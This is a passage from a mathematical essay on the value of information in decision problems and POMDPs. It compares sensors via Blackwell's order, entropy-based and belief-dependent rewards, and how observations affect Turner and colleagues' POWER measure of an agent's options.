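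The theorem covers every decision problem, not only every goal in one problem. With two doors, the noisy sensor gains $0.3\,|r_x - r_y|$ and the patchy sensor gains $0.25\,|r_x - r_y|$, so the noisy sensor is better for every goal with $r_x \neq r_y$, even though the Blackwell order doesn't rank the two. Once the agent has the third door, the better sensor depends on the goal. The patchy sensor is better when $r_w$ is below the larger of $r_x$ and $r_y$ but more than 60% of the way up from the smaller one. With independent uniform rewards, the patchy sensor is better for 2/15 of goals and the noisy one for 8/15. Neither sensor helps with the remaining third, for which $w$ is the best door.

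### Comparing sensors in a POMDP

In a POMDP the agent can read its sensor at every step while the hidden state changes. Krishnamurthy's corresponding result is that if two POMDPs differ only in their sensors, and one sensor ranks above the other in the Blackwell order, the agent with the higher-ranked sensor does at least as well from every belief. This is useful because computing either POMDP's optimal value may be infeasible, whereas checking whether $B = AR$ has a solution is a linear programme.

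He also considers an agent that chooses between a high-resolution and a low-resolution mode at each step, where the mode affects only the agent's observations and costs. If the high-resolution mode ranks above the low-resolution one in the Blackwell order and has a lower immediate cost at the current belief, counting both the cost of using it and the cost of errors, then choosing it is optimal even when all future steps are counted. Without the Blackwell condition, a mode with a lower immediate cost might leave the agent worse informed later.

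Adding noise to a sensor's output always gives a lower-ranked sensor, but distorting the state before the sensor reads it may not. Suppose a sensor detects whether a prize is in box 1, and someone swaps boxes 1 and 2 before the reading. The sensor now detects whether the prize was originally in box 2, and adding noise to either version's output can't reproduce the other's. Krishnamurthy (2018), in *New Sufficient Conditions for Lower Bounding the Optimal Policy of a POMDP using Lehmann Precision*, points out that in a social network where each level sees a distorted version of what the level above it saw, polling people further from the source need not be worse in Blackwell's sense.

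The same paper proposes a condition, Lehmann precision, that ranks more pairs of sensors than the Blackwell order does when the hidden states have a natural order, such as low, medium and high. In one example, an even sensor is right 80% of the time in every state, while an uneven sensor is right 90% of the time in the low state, 70% in the medium state and 80% in the high state. Lehmann precision ranks the uneven sensor above the even one, but the Blackwell order doesn't. The paper claims that when the choice of sensor doesn't affect the hidden state, ranking sensors by Lehmann precision needs no condition on the rewards.

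That claim is too strong, since Blackwell's theorem implies that some decision problem reverses the ranking. Suppose the three states are equally likely and the agent can accept a bet that loses 1 in the low state, pays 5 in the medium state and pays nothing in the high state. The even sensor reports medium as low 10% of the time, so the agent declines the bet after a report of "low" and has an expected payoff of 1.43. The uneven sensor makes that error 20% of the time, so the agent always accepts the bet, even after "low", and has an expected payoff of 1.33.

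### Which measures are the value of some problem

When there are only two hidden states, simple choices show where two sensors differ. In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) consider an agent that can accept or refuse a gamble on a coin. Accepting pays $1-r$ if the coin shows heads and $-r$ if it shows tails, and refusing pays nothing. The agent should accept when its probability of heads is above the cutoff $r$. If the agent starts out thinking heads and tails are equally likely, the two sensors are worth the following amounts.

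| Cutoff $r$ | Noisy sensor | Patchy sensor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.7 | 0.050 | 0.075 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.025 |

Cutoffs below 0.5 mirror those above it, so the noisy sensor is better between 0.4 and 0.6 and the patchy sensor is better outside that range. With two states, one source ranks at least as high as another in the Blackwell order exactly when it is worth at least as much at every cutoff. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* describes an equivalent test, which checks whether one source's posteriors are a more spread-out version of the other's.

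Frankel and Kamenica prove that, for two states, the value of information in any decision problem equals its value in some weighted collection of these gambles. The weight at a cutoff measures how sharply the graph of optimal value bends there. A goal at the two doors puts all its weight on a cutoff of 0.5. Equal weights on all cutoffs correspond to measuring uncertainty by the variance $b(1-b)$, and by that measure the patchy sensor scores higher, 0.125 to 0.09. Entropy gives cutoff $r$ a weight proportional to $1/(r(1-r))$, which grows without limit near 0 and 1. Measuring information in bits therefore gives heavy weight to problems in which an agent should act only when it is almost certain, which is where the patchy sensor does best.

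Their main theorem applies to any finite number of states and identifies every measure of information that is the value of news in some decision problem. Such a measure assigns a number to each change of belief, and it must meet three conditions:

- News that leaves the belief unchanged counts as zero.
- No news counts as negative.
- When the agent receives two pieces of news, the expected total doesn't depend on their order.

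The last condition rules out some natural measures of news, such as how far the probability of heads moves. Learning the coin's face from an even belief moves the probability by 0.5, and a noisy report after that moves it no further. If the noisy report comes first, it moves the probability by 0.3, and learning the face then moves it by another 0.32 on average, for a total of 0.62. This measure therefore doesn't give the value of news in any decision problem. Squared distance satisfies the condition, since both orders give 0.25. Frankel and Kamenica show that no metric (a distance in the usual mathematical sense) can satisfy it.

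A measure of a source, taken before the news arrives, equals the value of information in some decision problem exactly when it is the expected decrease in some concave function of the belief. The gain in bits and the gain in POWER both meet this condition, but each is the value of information for a particular kind of agent.

Frankel and Kamenica add that no decision problem with finite payoffs has entropy as its cost of uncertainty. POWER requires rewards within a fixed range, which limits how steeply this cost can rise as the agent moves away from certainty, whereas entropy rises infinitely steeply at that point. So no bounded distribution of goals makes the gain in POWER proportional to the gain in bits at every belief, which is a stronger result than the coin example gives.

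### Investors who should count bits

Bits do rank all sources in one economic setting. In *Entropy and the value of information for investors*, Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano (2013) observe that the Blackwell order leaves most pairs of sources unranked, and look for a class of agents and problems that can complete the order. Their agents are investors who may buy information before choosing an investment, and who may also decide not to invest.

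The investors' utility must fall to minus infinity as wealth approaches zero, so they never risk ruin, and their aversion to proportional risks must not fall as they get richer. The investments must have an expected return of zero or less at the investor's prior belief. For example, an asset that returns −7, 2 or 3 in three equally likely states loses money on average, but it becomes attractive to an investor who rules out the first state.

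"Entropy and the Value of Information for Investors" defines one source as dominating another if, whenever every investor in the class would refuse to buy the first at some price, they would all refuse the second at that price too. The paper proves that this ranking is complete and agrees exactly with information gain in bits. The proof shows that the investor with logarithmic utility is willing to pay the most, so the whole class refuses a source at a given price exactly when that investor does.

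Suppose the logarithmic investor can bet on the coin at even odds. After a noisy report of heads, its best bet multiplies its wealth by 1.6 if the coin shows heads and by 0.4 if it shows tails. After a patchy reading that shows the face, it doubles its wealth, and after a blank it doesn't bet. The expected base-2 logarithm of the growth factor is 0.278 for the noisy sensor and 0.5 for the patchy one, which equals each sensor's information gain in bits. The investor would therefore pay up to 17.5% of its wealth for the noisy sensor and up to 29.3% for the patchy one.

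The result is about the class and the range of investments taken together, so an individual investor may still prefer the source with fewer bits. If an investor has 100 and can stake only 1 on the coin at even odds, risk hardly matters. The noisy sensor is then worth about 0.6, because the investor wins 80% of the bets, while the patchy sensor is worth about 0.5, because half the time it gives no reason to bet. The same applies to the agent at the two doors, which cannot stake more when it is surer.

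Cabrales and colleagues also prove that no numerical score can represent a version of their ranking that must hold for every prior. Consider one alarm that rings half the time when the coin shows heads and never when it shows tails, and another that rings half the time on tails and never on heads. If heads has probability 0.2, the heads alarm provides 0.27 bits and the tails alarm 0.17. If heads has probability 0.8, the figures swap. The Blackwell order doesn't depend on the prior, but it doesn't rank these two alarms.

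### Averaging fixes a ranking by fixing the goals

Average optimal value gives each source a number, so it ranks every pair. The ranking depends on the distribution of goals and on the agent's other options. At the two doors with independent uniform rewards, the noisy sensor leads. Now add $k$ doors to known outcomes, each with its own uniform reward. Extending the three-door calculation, with $m$ again the probability of the likelier face, gives

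$$\mathrm{POWER}(m) = \frac{k}{k+1} + \frac{2\,(1 + m + \dots + m^{k+1})}{(k+1)(k+2)(k+3)}.$$

For the noisy sensor $m$ is 0.8, and for the patchy sensor we average the values at $m = 1$ and $m = 0.5$.

| Known doors | POWER with noisy sensor | POWER with patchy sensor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.6000 | 0.5833 |
| 1 | 0.7033 | 0.6979 |
| 2 | 0.7651 | 0.7646 |
| 3 | 0.8060 | 0.8078 |

With three known doors, the patchy sensor ranks higher. The agent usually has a good safe option, so it opens an uncertain door only when it is quite sure of the coin, and only the patchy sensor can make it that sure. The same reversal can happen with a single known door if we change the distribution of goals, for example by making $w$ worth 0.9 to every agent.

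When the Blackwell order doesn't rank two sources, which one is more informative depends on the goal. Someone who ranks all sources by one number has, in effect, chosen a decision problem. Mensch (2018), in *Cardinal Representations of Information*, proves that for a given prior, any ranking of sources that respects the Blackwell order and meets some standard consistency axioms matches the ranking by expected utility in some decision problem.

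Even with the goals and options fixed, the ranking by POWER can change as the agent learns. In the two-door example, the noisy sensor gives higher average POWER when the agent's belief in the likelier face is below 0.6, and the patchy sensor does when it is above 0.6. An agent that is 90% sure has an average POWER of 0.633 with or without the noisy sensor, and 0.650 after reading the patchy one.

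## Counting what the information costs

The comparisons so far assumed that an agent could read a sensor without using a step or giving up an option. If reading the sensor does either, convexity alone doesn't determine whether the agent should read it.

### What Jensen's inequality compares

Let $b^a$ be the belief that the agent would hold after action $a$ if it observed nothing:

$$b^a(s') = \sum_s P(s'|s,a)\,b(s).$$

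The posteriors after looking average to $b^{\text{look}}$, so by Jensen's inequality, looking gives at least as much expected POWER as taking the same action without observing the result. An agent that declines to look ends up at $b^{\text{decline}}$ instead, which can differ from $b^{\text{look}}$ if looking takes time, closes off options or disturbs the world.

Skyrms points out that Good's proof uses the same symbols for states and acts before and after the experiment, so the proof cannot represent an experiment that changes either.

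To compare actions that lead to different places, we need the definition of a power-seeking action that Turner and colleagues give. At a state $s$, action $a$ seeks more POWER than action $a'$ when

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_a\sim T(s,a)}\big[\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s_a,\gamma)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{s_{a'}\sim T(s,a')}\big[\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s_{a'},\gamma)\big],$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the distribution of next states. The definition is relative, since it always compares one action with another, and because of the $\ge$ sign two actions that tie each count as seeking more than the other. For hidden states, we replace the next state with the next belief and average over observations:

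$$\sum_o P(o|b,a)\,\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(b_{a,o},\gamma) \;\ge\; \sum_o P(o|b,a')\,\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(b_{a',o},\gamma).$$

If declining reveals nothing, the difference between looking and declining splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\sum_o P(o)\,\mathrm{POWER}(b_{\text{look},o}) - \mathrm{POWER}(b^{\text{look}})}_{\text{gain from seeing}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{POWER}(b^{\text{look}}) - \mathrm{POWER}(b^{\text{decline}})}_{\text{effect of the action itself}}.$$

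Because optimal value is convex in belief, the gain from an observation is never negative. The action that produces the observation can itself raise or lower value, so we have to calculate its effect.

### A look that closes the other doors

Suppose the agent faces the two doors with the hidden coin and some known doors, each of which leads to its own outcome whatever the coin shows. The agent first chooses whether to look at the coin, and looking locks all the known doors. It then opens one of the unlocked doors. All rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the step spent on looking does not affect the agent's value and only the final outcome matters. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER is continuous in the discount rate up to and including 1, so a strict difference in the limit also holds for $\gamma$ slightly below 1.

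An agent that looks gets the better of $r_x$ and $r_y$, which averages 2/3, or 32/48.

An agent that declines can still open the left or right door blind. Call the value of this gamble $g = (r_x+r_y)/2$. With one known door, the agent gets the larger of $g$ and $r_w$. For a fixed $g$, averaging over $r_w$ gives

$$\int_0^g g\,dw + \int_g^1 w\,dw = g^2 + \frac{1-g^2}{2} = \frac{1+g^2}{2}.$$

We then need the average of $g^2$ over the two hidden rewards:

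$$\mathbb{E}[g^2] = \frac14\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 (x^2 + 2xy + y^2)\,dx\,dy = \frac14\Big(\frac13+\frac12+\frac13\Big) = \frac{7}{24}.$$

Declining is therefore worth $\frac12\big(1+\frac{7}{24}\big) = \frac{31}{48}$, and looking raises POWER by 1/48.

With two known doors, the agent that declines compares $g$ with the better of the two known rewards, which has density $2w$. For a fixed $g$ the average is

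$$\int_0^g g\cdot 2w\,dw + \int_g^1 w\cdot 2w\,dw = g^3 + \frac23(1-g^3) = \frac{2+g^3}{3}.$$

The average of $g^3$ is $\frac18\big(\frac14+\frac12+\frac12+\frac14\big) = \frac{3}{16}$, so declining is worth $\frac13\big(2+\frac{3}{16}\big) = \frac{35}{48}$. Looking now lowers POWER by 3/48.

In terms of the two parts above, an agent that locked the known doors without seeing the coin would have POWER 24/48. Seeing the coin raises POWER by 8/48 in both problems. Locking one known door lowers it by 7/48, and locking two lowers it by 11/48.

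The loss with two known doors can also be shown without integrals. An agent that declines to look can still take the better of two uniform rewards from the known doors, which is exactly what looking would give it on average, and it also has the blind gamble. Tarsney has a general version of this comparison called permuted inclusion, under which one situation ranks above another if its set of lotteries contains a relabelled copy of the other's. With two known doors, declining ranks strictly above looking, because relabelling $x$ and $y$ as the two known outcomes turns every lottery open to the informed agent into one the uninformed agent already has. With one known door, neither set contains a copy of the other.

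### Average gain and share of goals

With one known door, looking is better for exactly the goals that rank $x$ or $y$ highest. Each of the three rewards is equally likely to be the highest, so looking is better for two thirds of goals. With two known doors, it is better for half of goals, even though POWER falls. The table extends the calculation to zero and three known doors.

| Known doors | POWER after looking | POWER after declining | Goals for which looking is better | Their average gain | Average loss for the rest |
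| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.500 | All | 0.167 | – |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.646 | 2/3 | 0.156 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.729 | 1/2 | 0.142 | 0.267 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.782 | 2/5 | 0.128 | 0.278 |

With two known doors, gains and losses are equally common, but losses are nearly twice as large on average. When a goal loses, the loss is the full difference between its best known outcome and the better of $x$ and $y$. When a goal gains, the gain is measured against the better of its best known door and the blind gamble. The gamble is sometimes the better of these, which makes the gain smaller. Without the gamble, gains and losses would be the same size on average, and the average change would be zero.

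Tarsney's third proposition allows this even split, since it guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the situation that ranks higher by permuted inclusion. By Turner and colleagues' definition of "most", looking and declining both count as better for most goals here, because each is better for exactly half of the versions of any goal with four different rewards.

Looking can lower POWER even when it is better for most goals. Suppose again that there is one known door, but that the agent gets only a glimpse, which shows the coin's face correctly nine times in ten. Its average reward after looking is $(1+0.9)/3 \approx 0.633$, which is less than the 31/48 it averages without looking. But looking is better whenever $r_w$ is below the value of the glimpse. Since $r_w$ is uniform, the probability of this equals the average value of the glimpse, so looking is better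 for 63% of goals.

An action can also lead to higher POWER but be optimal for fewer goals. In the detour example from Turner and colleagues, north leads to POWER 3/4 and north-east to 2/3, but north is optimal for only a third of goals. One layout with these numbers has a room to the north where the agent can stay forever or walk on to a fork with two final outcomes. The north-east path goes straight to the fork. For the third of goals that rank the room highest, going north gives a permanently better outcome, by 1/4 on average. For the rest, going north only adds a stop on the way to the fork. The loss from that stop vanishes from POWER as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but it still makes north-east strictly better for those goals. The gain of 1/4 for a third of goals accounts for the entire difference of 1/12 between 3/4 and 2/3.

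Turner and colleagues describe this as the difference between a mean and something like a median, since POWER is an average of optimal values, while the probability that an action is optimal measures the share of goals for which it is best. They also show that the difference doesn't depend on rewards being uniform. For every bounded distribution of goals, North has at least as much POWER under most versions of that distribution, but it still doesn't tend to be optimal.

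Gathering information can be a detour of the same kind. Suppose there are three known doors, looking at the coin closes none of them, and the coin lies down a side corridor that adds one step and gives no reward. Seeing the coin raises POWER from 0.782 to 5/6, the average of the best of five rewards. But three fifths of goals rank a known door highest, and for them the walk to the coin wastes a step, so the optimal policy for most goals is to go straight to a door.

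### A look that takes time

With no known doors and $\gamma$ clearly below 1, the only disadvantage of looking is delay. Suppose the agent may look once, which takes one step, and must then open a door. It receives no reward while standing at the doors.

In reward per step, opening a door immediately is worth $(r_x+r_y)/2$ and looking first is worth $\gamma\max(r_x,r_y)$. These average 1/2 and $2\gamma/3$, so looking first is better on average when $\gamma > 3/4$.

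To count goals, write $M$ for the larger reward and $m$ for the smaller. Looking is better when

$$\gamma M > \frac{M+m}{2}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \frac mM < 2\gamma-1.$$

Given $M$, the smaller reward is uniform between 0 and $M$, so the ratio $m/M$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Looking is therefore better for a share $2\gamma-1$ of goals, or for none if $\gamma$ is below 1/2. This share is 80% at $\gamma=0.9$ and 20% at $\gamma=0.6$.

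In this problem the average and the count agree, because both favour looking exactly when $\gamma$ exceeds 3/4.

The same algebra applies when gathering information is risky instead of slow. Tarsney notes that when one set of lotteries lies in the interior of another, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept a small enough risk $p$ of a bad outcome to get the larger set.

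If the bad outcome at the two doors is worth 0, looking is worth $(1-p)M$, so $1-p$ takes the place of $\gamma$, and looking is better for a share $1-2p$ of goals. The largest acceptable risk depends on the goal. An agent with $r_x=0.9$ and $r_y=0.2$ should accept a risk of up to about 39%, but one with rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 should accept no more than about 8%. No positive risk is acceptable for every goal, because some goals assign $x$ and $y$ nearly equal rewards.

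The figure of 3/4 depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. If we add a constant $c$ to the reward of both outcomes and leave the doors at 0, looking is better on average when $\gamma(\frac23+c) > \frac12+c$. With $c=1$, that requires $\gamma$ above 0.9. At exactly 0.9 the averages tie, but looking is better for only 45% of goals, down from 80% with $c=0$. With $c=-1/2$, looking is better on average at every $\gamma$ above 0. The constant changes how much the agent loses by spending a step at the doors instead of in an outcome, without changing the difference in reward between the two outcomes. If the outcomes are bad enough, the agent gains by spending that step at the doors.

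If we add the constant to the doors as well, the total for every policy goes up by the same amount and the threshold returns to 3/4. To see what matters, let the doors pay $r_d$ per step. Looking is then better when

$$(1-\gamma)\,r_d + \gamma M > \frac{M+m}{2}.$$

The threshold of 3/4 came from fixing $r_d$ at 0, the bottom of the range. If we instead draw $r_d$ from the same uniform distribution as the other rewards, the left side averages $\frac12+\frac{\gamma}{6}$, which exceeds 1/2 for every positive $\gamma$. At $\gamma=1/2$, the condition reduces to $r_d > m$, so looking is better for two thirds of goals, compared with none when $r_d$ was 0. A delay therefore doesn't reduce average reward when every state's reward has the same distribution. It does so only if we assume that waiting gives less reward than the outcomes the agent is waiting for.

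The definition of a power-seeking action doesn't account for the delay, whatever we assume about $r_d$. After looking, the agent's POWER is 2/3 at every $\gamma$, because POWER subtracts the present reward and measures what the agent can get from there on. After opening a door, the agent is in a terminal state with POWER 1/2. Looking therefore seeks more POWER than opening either door, even when $\gamma=0.6$ and the doors give no reward, in which case only one goal in five benefits from looking.

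For the same reason, the example with locked doors needed a separate move for declining to look. If the agent could only look or open a door directly, looking would count as seeking more POWER than any alternative, even if it locked a hundred known doors. Each of those doors leads to a terminal state with POWER 1/2. An agent that knows its goal can pick the best of the hundred, which is worth about 0.99 on average, but comparing actions one at a time misses the value of that choice. To find out whether looking is better on average for a randomly drawn goal, we should compare the average optimal value of looking with the average value of the best alternative for each goal.

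### Free information as an idealisation

Good's theorem doesn't cover any of these cases. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, note that the word "free" in it rules out costs of money, time and opportunity. Good's advice doesn't require anyone to have every accountant check a tax return, or to read everything on a subject before writing a paper about it. Graves (1989) adds that Good's own argument is about evidence the decision-maker already has, and that time is essential to the value of evidence she could acquire later.

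Wheeler reports that Bayesians commonly reply to supposed counterexamples by saying that the examples hide a cost of learning. Once that cost is explicit, the agent weighs the quality of its choice against what the choice costs. This describes the locked doors well, but the theorem then contributes little, because the answer depends entirely on the weighing.

Ahmed and Salow argue that free looking can also be a mistake, and that better advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question. Looking is then rational only as a way of doing so. In the example with the locked doors, looking and making the act depend on the answer happen together, but they can be separated. Suppose a friend who has already seen the coin will open whichever of the left and right doors leads to the outcome the agent asks for. Which door opens then depends on the coin, although the agent never looks. No door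 closes, and with one known door the agent's POWER is 3/4 instead of 32/48. The loss of POWER in the original example therefore came from the particular way the agent got the information.

Tarsney grants that information is almost never free and that most choices, if not all, close off possibilities that other choices leave open. He defends the idealisation by comparing it to results about infinitely repeated games, which are informative even though no real game goes on forever. He suggests that his notions of power may likewise approximately describe some real choices.

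The approximation improves steadily as the agent becomes more patient if looking only causes delay, but not if looking removes options. At the two doors with $\gamma=0.99$, looking is better for 98% of goals, close to the result for free information. With one known door that locks when the agent looks, a third of goals do worse if the agent looks, however close $\gamma$ is to 1, and their average loss is 1/4. In Tarsney's terms, the lotteries open to the agent that looks range from "certainly $x$" to "certainly $y$", while those open to the agent that declines range from an even chance of $x$ or $y$ to "certainly $w$". The two sets share only the even chance, so neither includes the other and his results about inclusion don't apply.

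## Choosing what the goals are about: states, observations, histories or beliefs

So far, every calculation has used goals that are reward functions over hidden states. A goal could instead depend on the agent's beliefs, or on its whole history of observations and actions. A free observation can harm some goals of these kinds, and looking at something irrelevant can appear to give the agent power.

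### Rewards on hidden states

When rewards are assigned to hidden states, the reward $R(b)$ at a belief $b$ is the average of those rewards, weighted by the probability $b$ gives each state, so it is linear in $b$. For example, if the only hidden fact is how a coin landed, $R(\text{heads})$ and $R(\text{tails})$ determine the reward at every belief. Information can then raise an agent's value only by changing what it does.

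### A coin that affects nothing

Suppose a fair coin has been tossed and has no effect on anything, and the agent's only choice is whether to look at it. Let the rewards for heads and tails be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that never looks expects $(r_H + r_T)/2$ per step. An agent that looks gets $r_H$ or $r_T$ with equal probability, so it expects the same amount. Looking doesn't help with any goal, and the average value over goals is 1/2 per step either way.

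Now suppose that someone rewrites the problem as a belief process and treats it as an ordinary, fully observed process with three states, "unsure", "sure of heads" and "sure of tails". The usual recipe for POWER draws a separate uniform reward for each state, so the agent gets $r_U$ if it declines to look and $(r_H+r_T)/2$ on average if it looks. It chooses the larger, which averages 31/48, as in the choice between a single known door and a blind gamble. An agent that cannot look gets $r_U$, which averages 1/2, so the ability to look at an irrelevant coin appears to be worth 7/48.

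The arithmetic is correct, but drawing the rewards separately changes the set of goals. It now includes goals with $r_U = 1$ and $r_H = r_T = 0$, which reward the agent for not knowing. No reward function over heads and tails does that, because the linear rule requires $r_U = (r_H+r_T)/2$.

The error grows with the number of sensors. If the agent can choose between looking and taking one reading of the 80% sensor, the reading leads to two further beliefs, each with its own reward, and the average rises to about 0.70. With enough sensors of different accuracies, the average approaches 1, the highest possible reward, even though they all measure a coin that makes no difference.

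The no-loss claim also fails. If someone shows the agent the coin unasked, its value changes from $r_U$ to $(r_H+r_T)/2$, which is lower for half of all goals, while the average over goals stays at 1/2. The supposed gain of 7/48 therefore comes entirely from letting the agent choose whether to see the coin.

### Rewards that depend on the belief itself

Designers sometimes want to reward an agent for what it knows. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (2010), give the example of surveillance, which never ends in a decision that could be rewarded. They also consider an agent that has to find out where a hidden object is. The agent can succeed without seeing the object, by checking every other location, but a reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot reflect that. Adding the whole history to the state would solve the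 problem, but the number of states would explode.

They acknowledge the objection that information is always a means, so a properly specified problem would reward only what the agent does with it. They answer that designers sometimes separate collecting information from using it, and do not know in advance what the information will be for.

Their model, the ρ-POMDP, keeps the hidden states, actions and observations of a POMDP but allows the reward $\rho(b,a)$ to be any function of the belief and the action. One example is negative Shannon entropy, with a constant added so that it is zero when the agent knows nothing. With this reward, the agent gains from observing the irrelevant coin. It earns 0 per step with an even belief, 0.278 after one reading of the 80% sensor, and 1 after seeing the coin.

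Araya-López and colleagues prove that optimal value is convex in the belief whenever $\rho$ is. They use the earlier induction on the Bellman equation, with a convex reward in place of a linear one. The no-loss claim therefore holds for every goal with convex $\rho$. If $\rho$ is strictly convex, as negative entropy is, any free observation that might change the belief strictly raises the agent's value.

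Rewarding an agent for knowledge with a convex function of its belief is like giving it an extra decision in which that knowledge is useful. Similarly, each concave measure of uncertainty was the shortfall for some decision problem. In the coin example, an ordinary POMDP reproduces the reward $\rho(b) = \max(b, 1-b)$ if the agent must guess the face at every step and earns 1 for each correct guess.

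POWER stays convex too. The Bellman equation gives

$$V^*(b) - \rho(b) = \gamma\max_a\sum_o P(o|b,a)\,V^*(b_{a,o})$$

when $\rho$ depends only on the belief, and the right side is convex. But a gain in average optimal value no longer guarantees a gain in POWER, because the observation now raises the present reward, which POWER subtracts. If someone tosses the irrelevant coin again before every step, seeing it now raises the agent's value but leaves its POWER where it was.

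### When the reward favours ignorance

Molloy (2026), in *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions*, points to tasks in which the controller should keep uncertainty high, such as covert or privacy-preserving control. One suitable reward is minus the sum of the absolute differences between the belief's probabilities and those of the uniform belief. For a coin believed to land heads with probability $b$, that is $-|2b-1|$. Most rewards for uncertainty are concave, so proofs that rely on convexity are of little use for them.

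At the irrelevant coin, an agent with this reward gets 0 per step while it is unsure and −1 per step once it knows. A free observation therefore lowers its reward by the largest possible amount. The agent can still act as if it had not looked, as in Good's argument, but its reward depends on what it believes, and it cannot stop believing what it saw. If it can refuse the observation, it does so and loses nothing.

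Some rewards make information good from one belief and bad from another. In *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021), one reward is 1 whenever the agent's probability for some location of a visitor exceeds a fixed threshold. A similar reward for the coin is 1 whenever the agent's probability for heads or tails exceeds 0.7. One reading of the 80% sensor moves an agent with an even belief to a probability of 0.8 or 0.2 for heads, so its reward rises from 0 to 1. An agent that is 80% sure of heads has a reward of 1 before the reading. Afterwards it is 94% sure with probability 0.68 and has an even belief with probability 0.32, so its expected reward falls to 0.68.

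Even without convexity, we can bound the expected harm from an observation if the reward is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance the belief moves. Molloy proves that optimal value is then also Lipschitz for every discount rate below 1. Earlier results for infinite horizons covered only discount rates below 0.5. His proof extends the value function from beliefs to weights that need not add up to one, which makes the probability of each observation cancel, much as in the proof of convexity. Because optimal value is Lipschitz, an observation's expected harm is at most a constant times the average distance it moves the belief. The threshold reward jumps, so it is neither convex nor Lipschitz, and the bound doesn't cover it. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* handles such rewards by sampling possible futures, which requires no condition on the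 reward.

### Goals over histories

In a 2021 essay, Turner asked how the tendency to keep options open depends on what goals are about. His example is an agent that sees a small black-and-white image, say of four pixels, and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards changes what it sees. If it flips the second pixel first, it keeps control of the image.

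Suppose a goal assigns a separate utility to each complete sequence of images. Flipping the first pixel leads to one sequence, while flipping the second leaves 49 moves with four choices each, which gives $4^{49}$, or about $3\times10^{29}$, possible sequences. If we shuffle the utilities among all these sequences, the one that follows flipping the first pixel is the best in only about one shuffle in $3\times10^{29}$.

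A goal could also assign utilities to sequences of actions and images together. A dead agent can still choose pixels, even though its choices have no effect, and such a goal may prefer some of those choices to others. Each first move then leads to $4^{49}$ histories. Swapping these two sets of histories turns any version of a goal that favours the second pixel into one that favours the first. Turner concluded that optimal behaviour for such goals tends to look like random twitching.

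A goal over states lies between these cases. If the agent maximises its average reward per step and the last image stays on the screen forever, only the last image matters. Turner counted one final state after death and all 16 images for a survivor, so survival is better in 16 versions out of 17. This is slightly too high, because only eight of the 16 images can be on the screen at the end. The agent flips exactly one pixel per step, so the number of black pixels alternates between odd and even.

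| What the goal is about | Futures after pixel 1 | Futures after pixel 2 | Versions of a goal that favour pixel 2 over pixel 1, or tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The final image | 1 | 8 | At least 8/9 |
| The sequence of images | 1 | $4^{49}$ | All but about one in $3\times10^{29}$ |
| The sequence of actions and images | $4^{49}$ | $4^{49}$ | At least half, and the same is true of pixel 1 |

Averaging gives the same fractions as counting, because the best of $n$ independent utilities drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$ has an average value of $n/(n+1)$. A dead agent's average value is 1/2 for goals over sequences of images and almost 1 for goals that also include actions.

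A reader of the essay recalled a chess experiment that seems to show the same effect. Programs that scored positions at random beat copies of themselves that searched fewer moves ahead, apparently because a deep search for the best random score favours moves that keep many replies open. The reader gave no details, so this is more an illustration than evidence.

### Why an observation is no longer free

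Turner's example has no hidden facts, so we return to the two doors to see how goals about histories affect the value of information. This time, someone shows the agent the coin before it chooses.

If goals are about sequences of observations, an agent that has seen heads ends with "heads, then $x$" or "heads, then $y$", while an agent that hasn't seen the coin ends with "$x$" or "$y$" alone. A goal can assign a different utility to each of these sequences. The informed agent can still choose the door it would have chosen without seeing the coin, but it can't produce the same outcome, because seeing the coin is part of the outcome. The observation can therefore lower the agent's utility even if its choice of door stays the same.

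For a fixed history $h$, each plan has a definite expected utility in each hidden state, so the value function $V_h(b)$ is still a maximum of linear functions and still convex. But an observation $o$ moves the agent from $V_h$ to a different function, $V_{h,o}$. Jensen's inequality compares values of a single function at several beliefs, so it doesn't relate $V_h$ to $V_{h,o}$.

With independent uniform utilities, we can count the goals that lose.

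| What the goal is about | Average value, coin hidden | Average value, coin shown | Goals that lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The outcome, $x$ or $y$ | 0.500 | 0.667 | None |
| The sequence of observations | 0.500 | 0.667 | 4/15, about 27% |
| The sequence of actions and observations | 0.617 | 0.667 | About 41% |

The average claim is true in all three rows, but the no-loss claim is true only in the first. In the second row, the informed agent receives the higher of two utilities after heads and the higher of two others after tails. This helps on average, but all four utilities may be lower than those of the histories without the coin. In the third row, a goal may assign more utility to opening one door than the other for its own sake, so the blind agent already averages 37/60 and seeing the coin adds only 1/20.

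Rewards on individual observations cause fewer problems. If the agent receives a fixed reward each time it sees a given image, the expected reward depends on the hidden state and the action, so it is again linear in the belief. A problem arises when the new observation itself adds or subtracts reward, because it then affects the agent's total reward apart from the information it provides.

### The dispute over the state space

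One objection to this whole approach is that if the answer depends so strongly on what counts as a state, a modeller might be able to produce any answer. A forum user called Ofer made this objection to Turner's work using the example of a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If we include the blog in the state, no two sequences of actions lead to the same state, so the process becomes a tree in which every state has the same number of branches. With an independent reward for each state, every state then has the same POWER. In effect, including the blog turns goals over states into goals over histories of actions.

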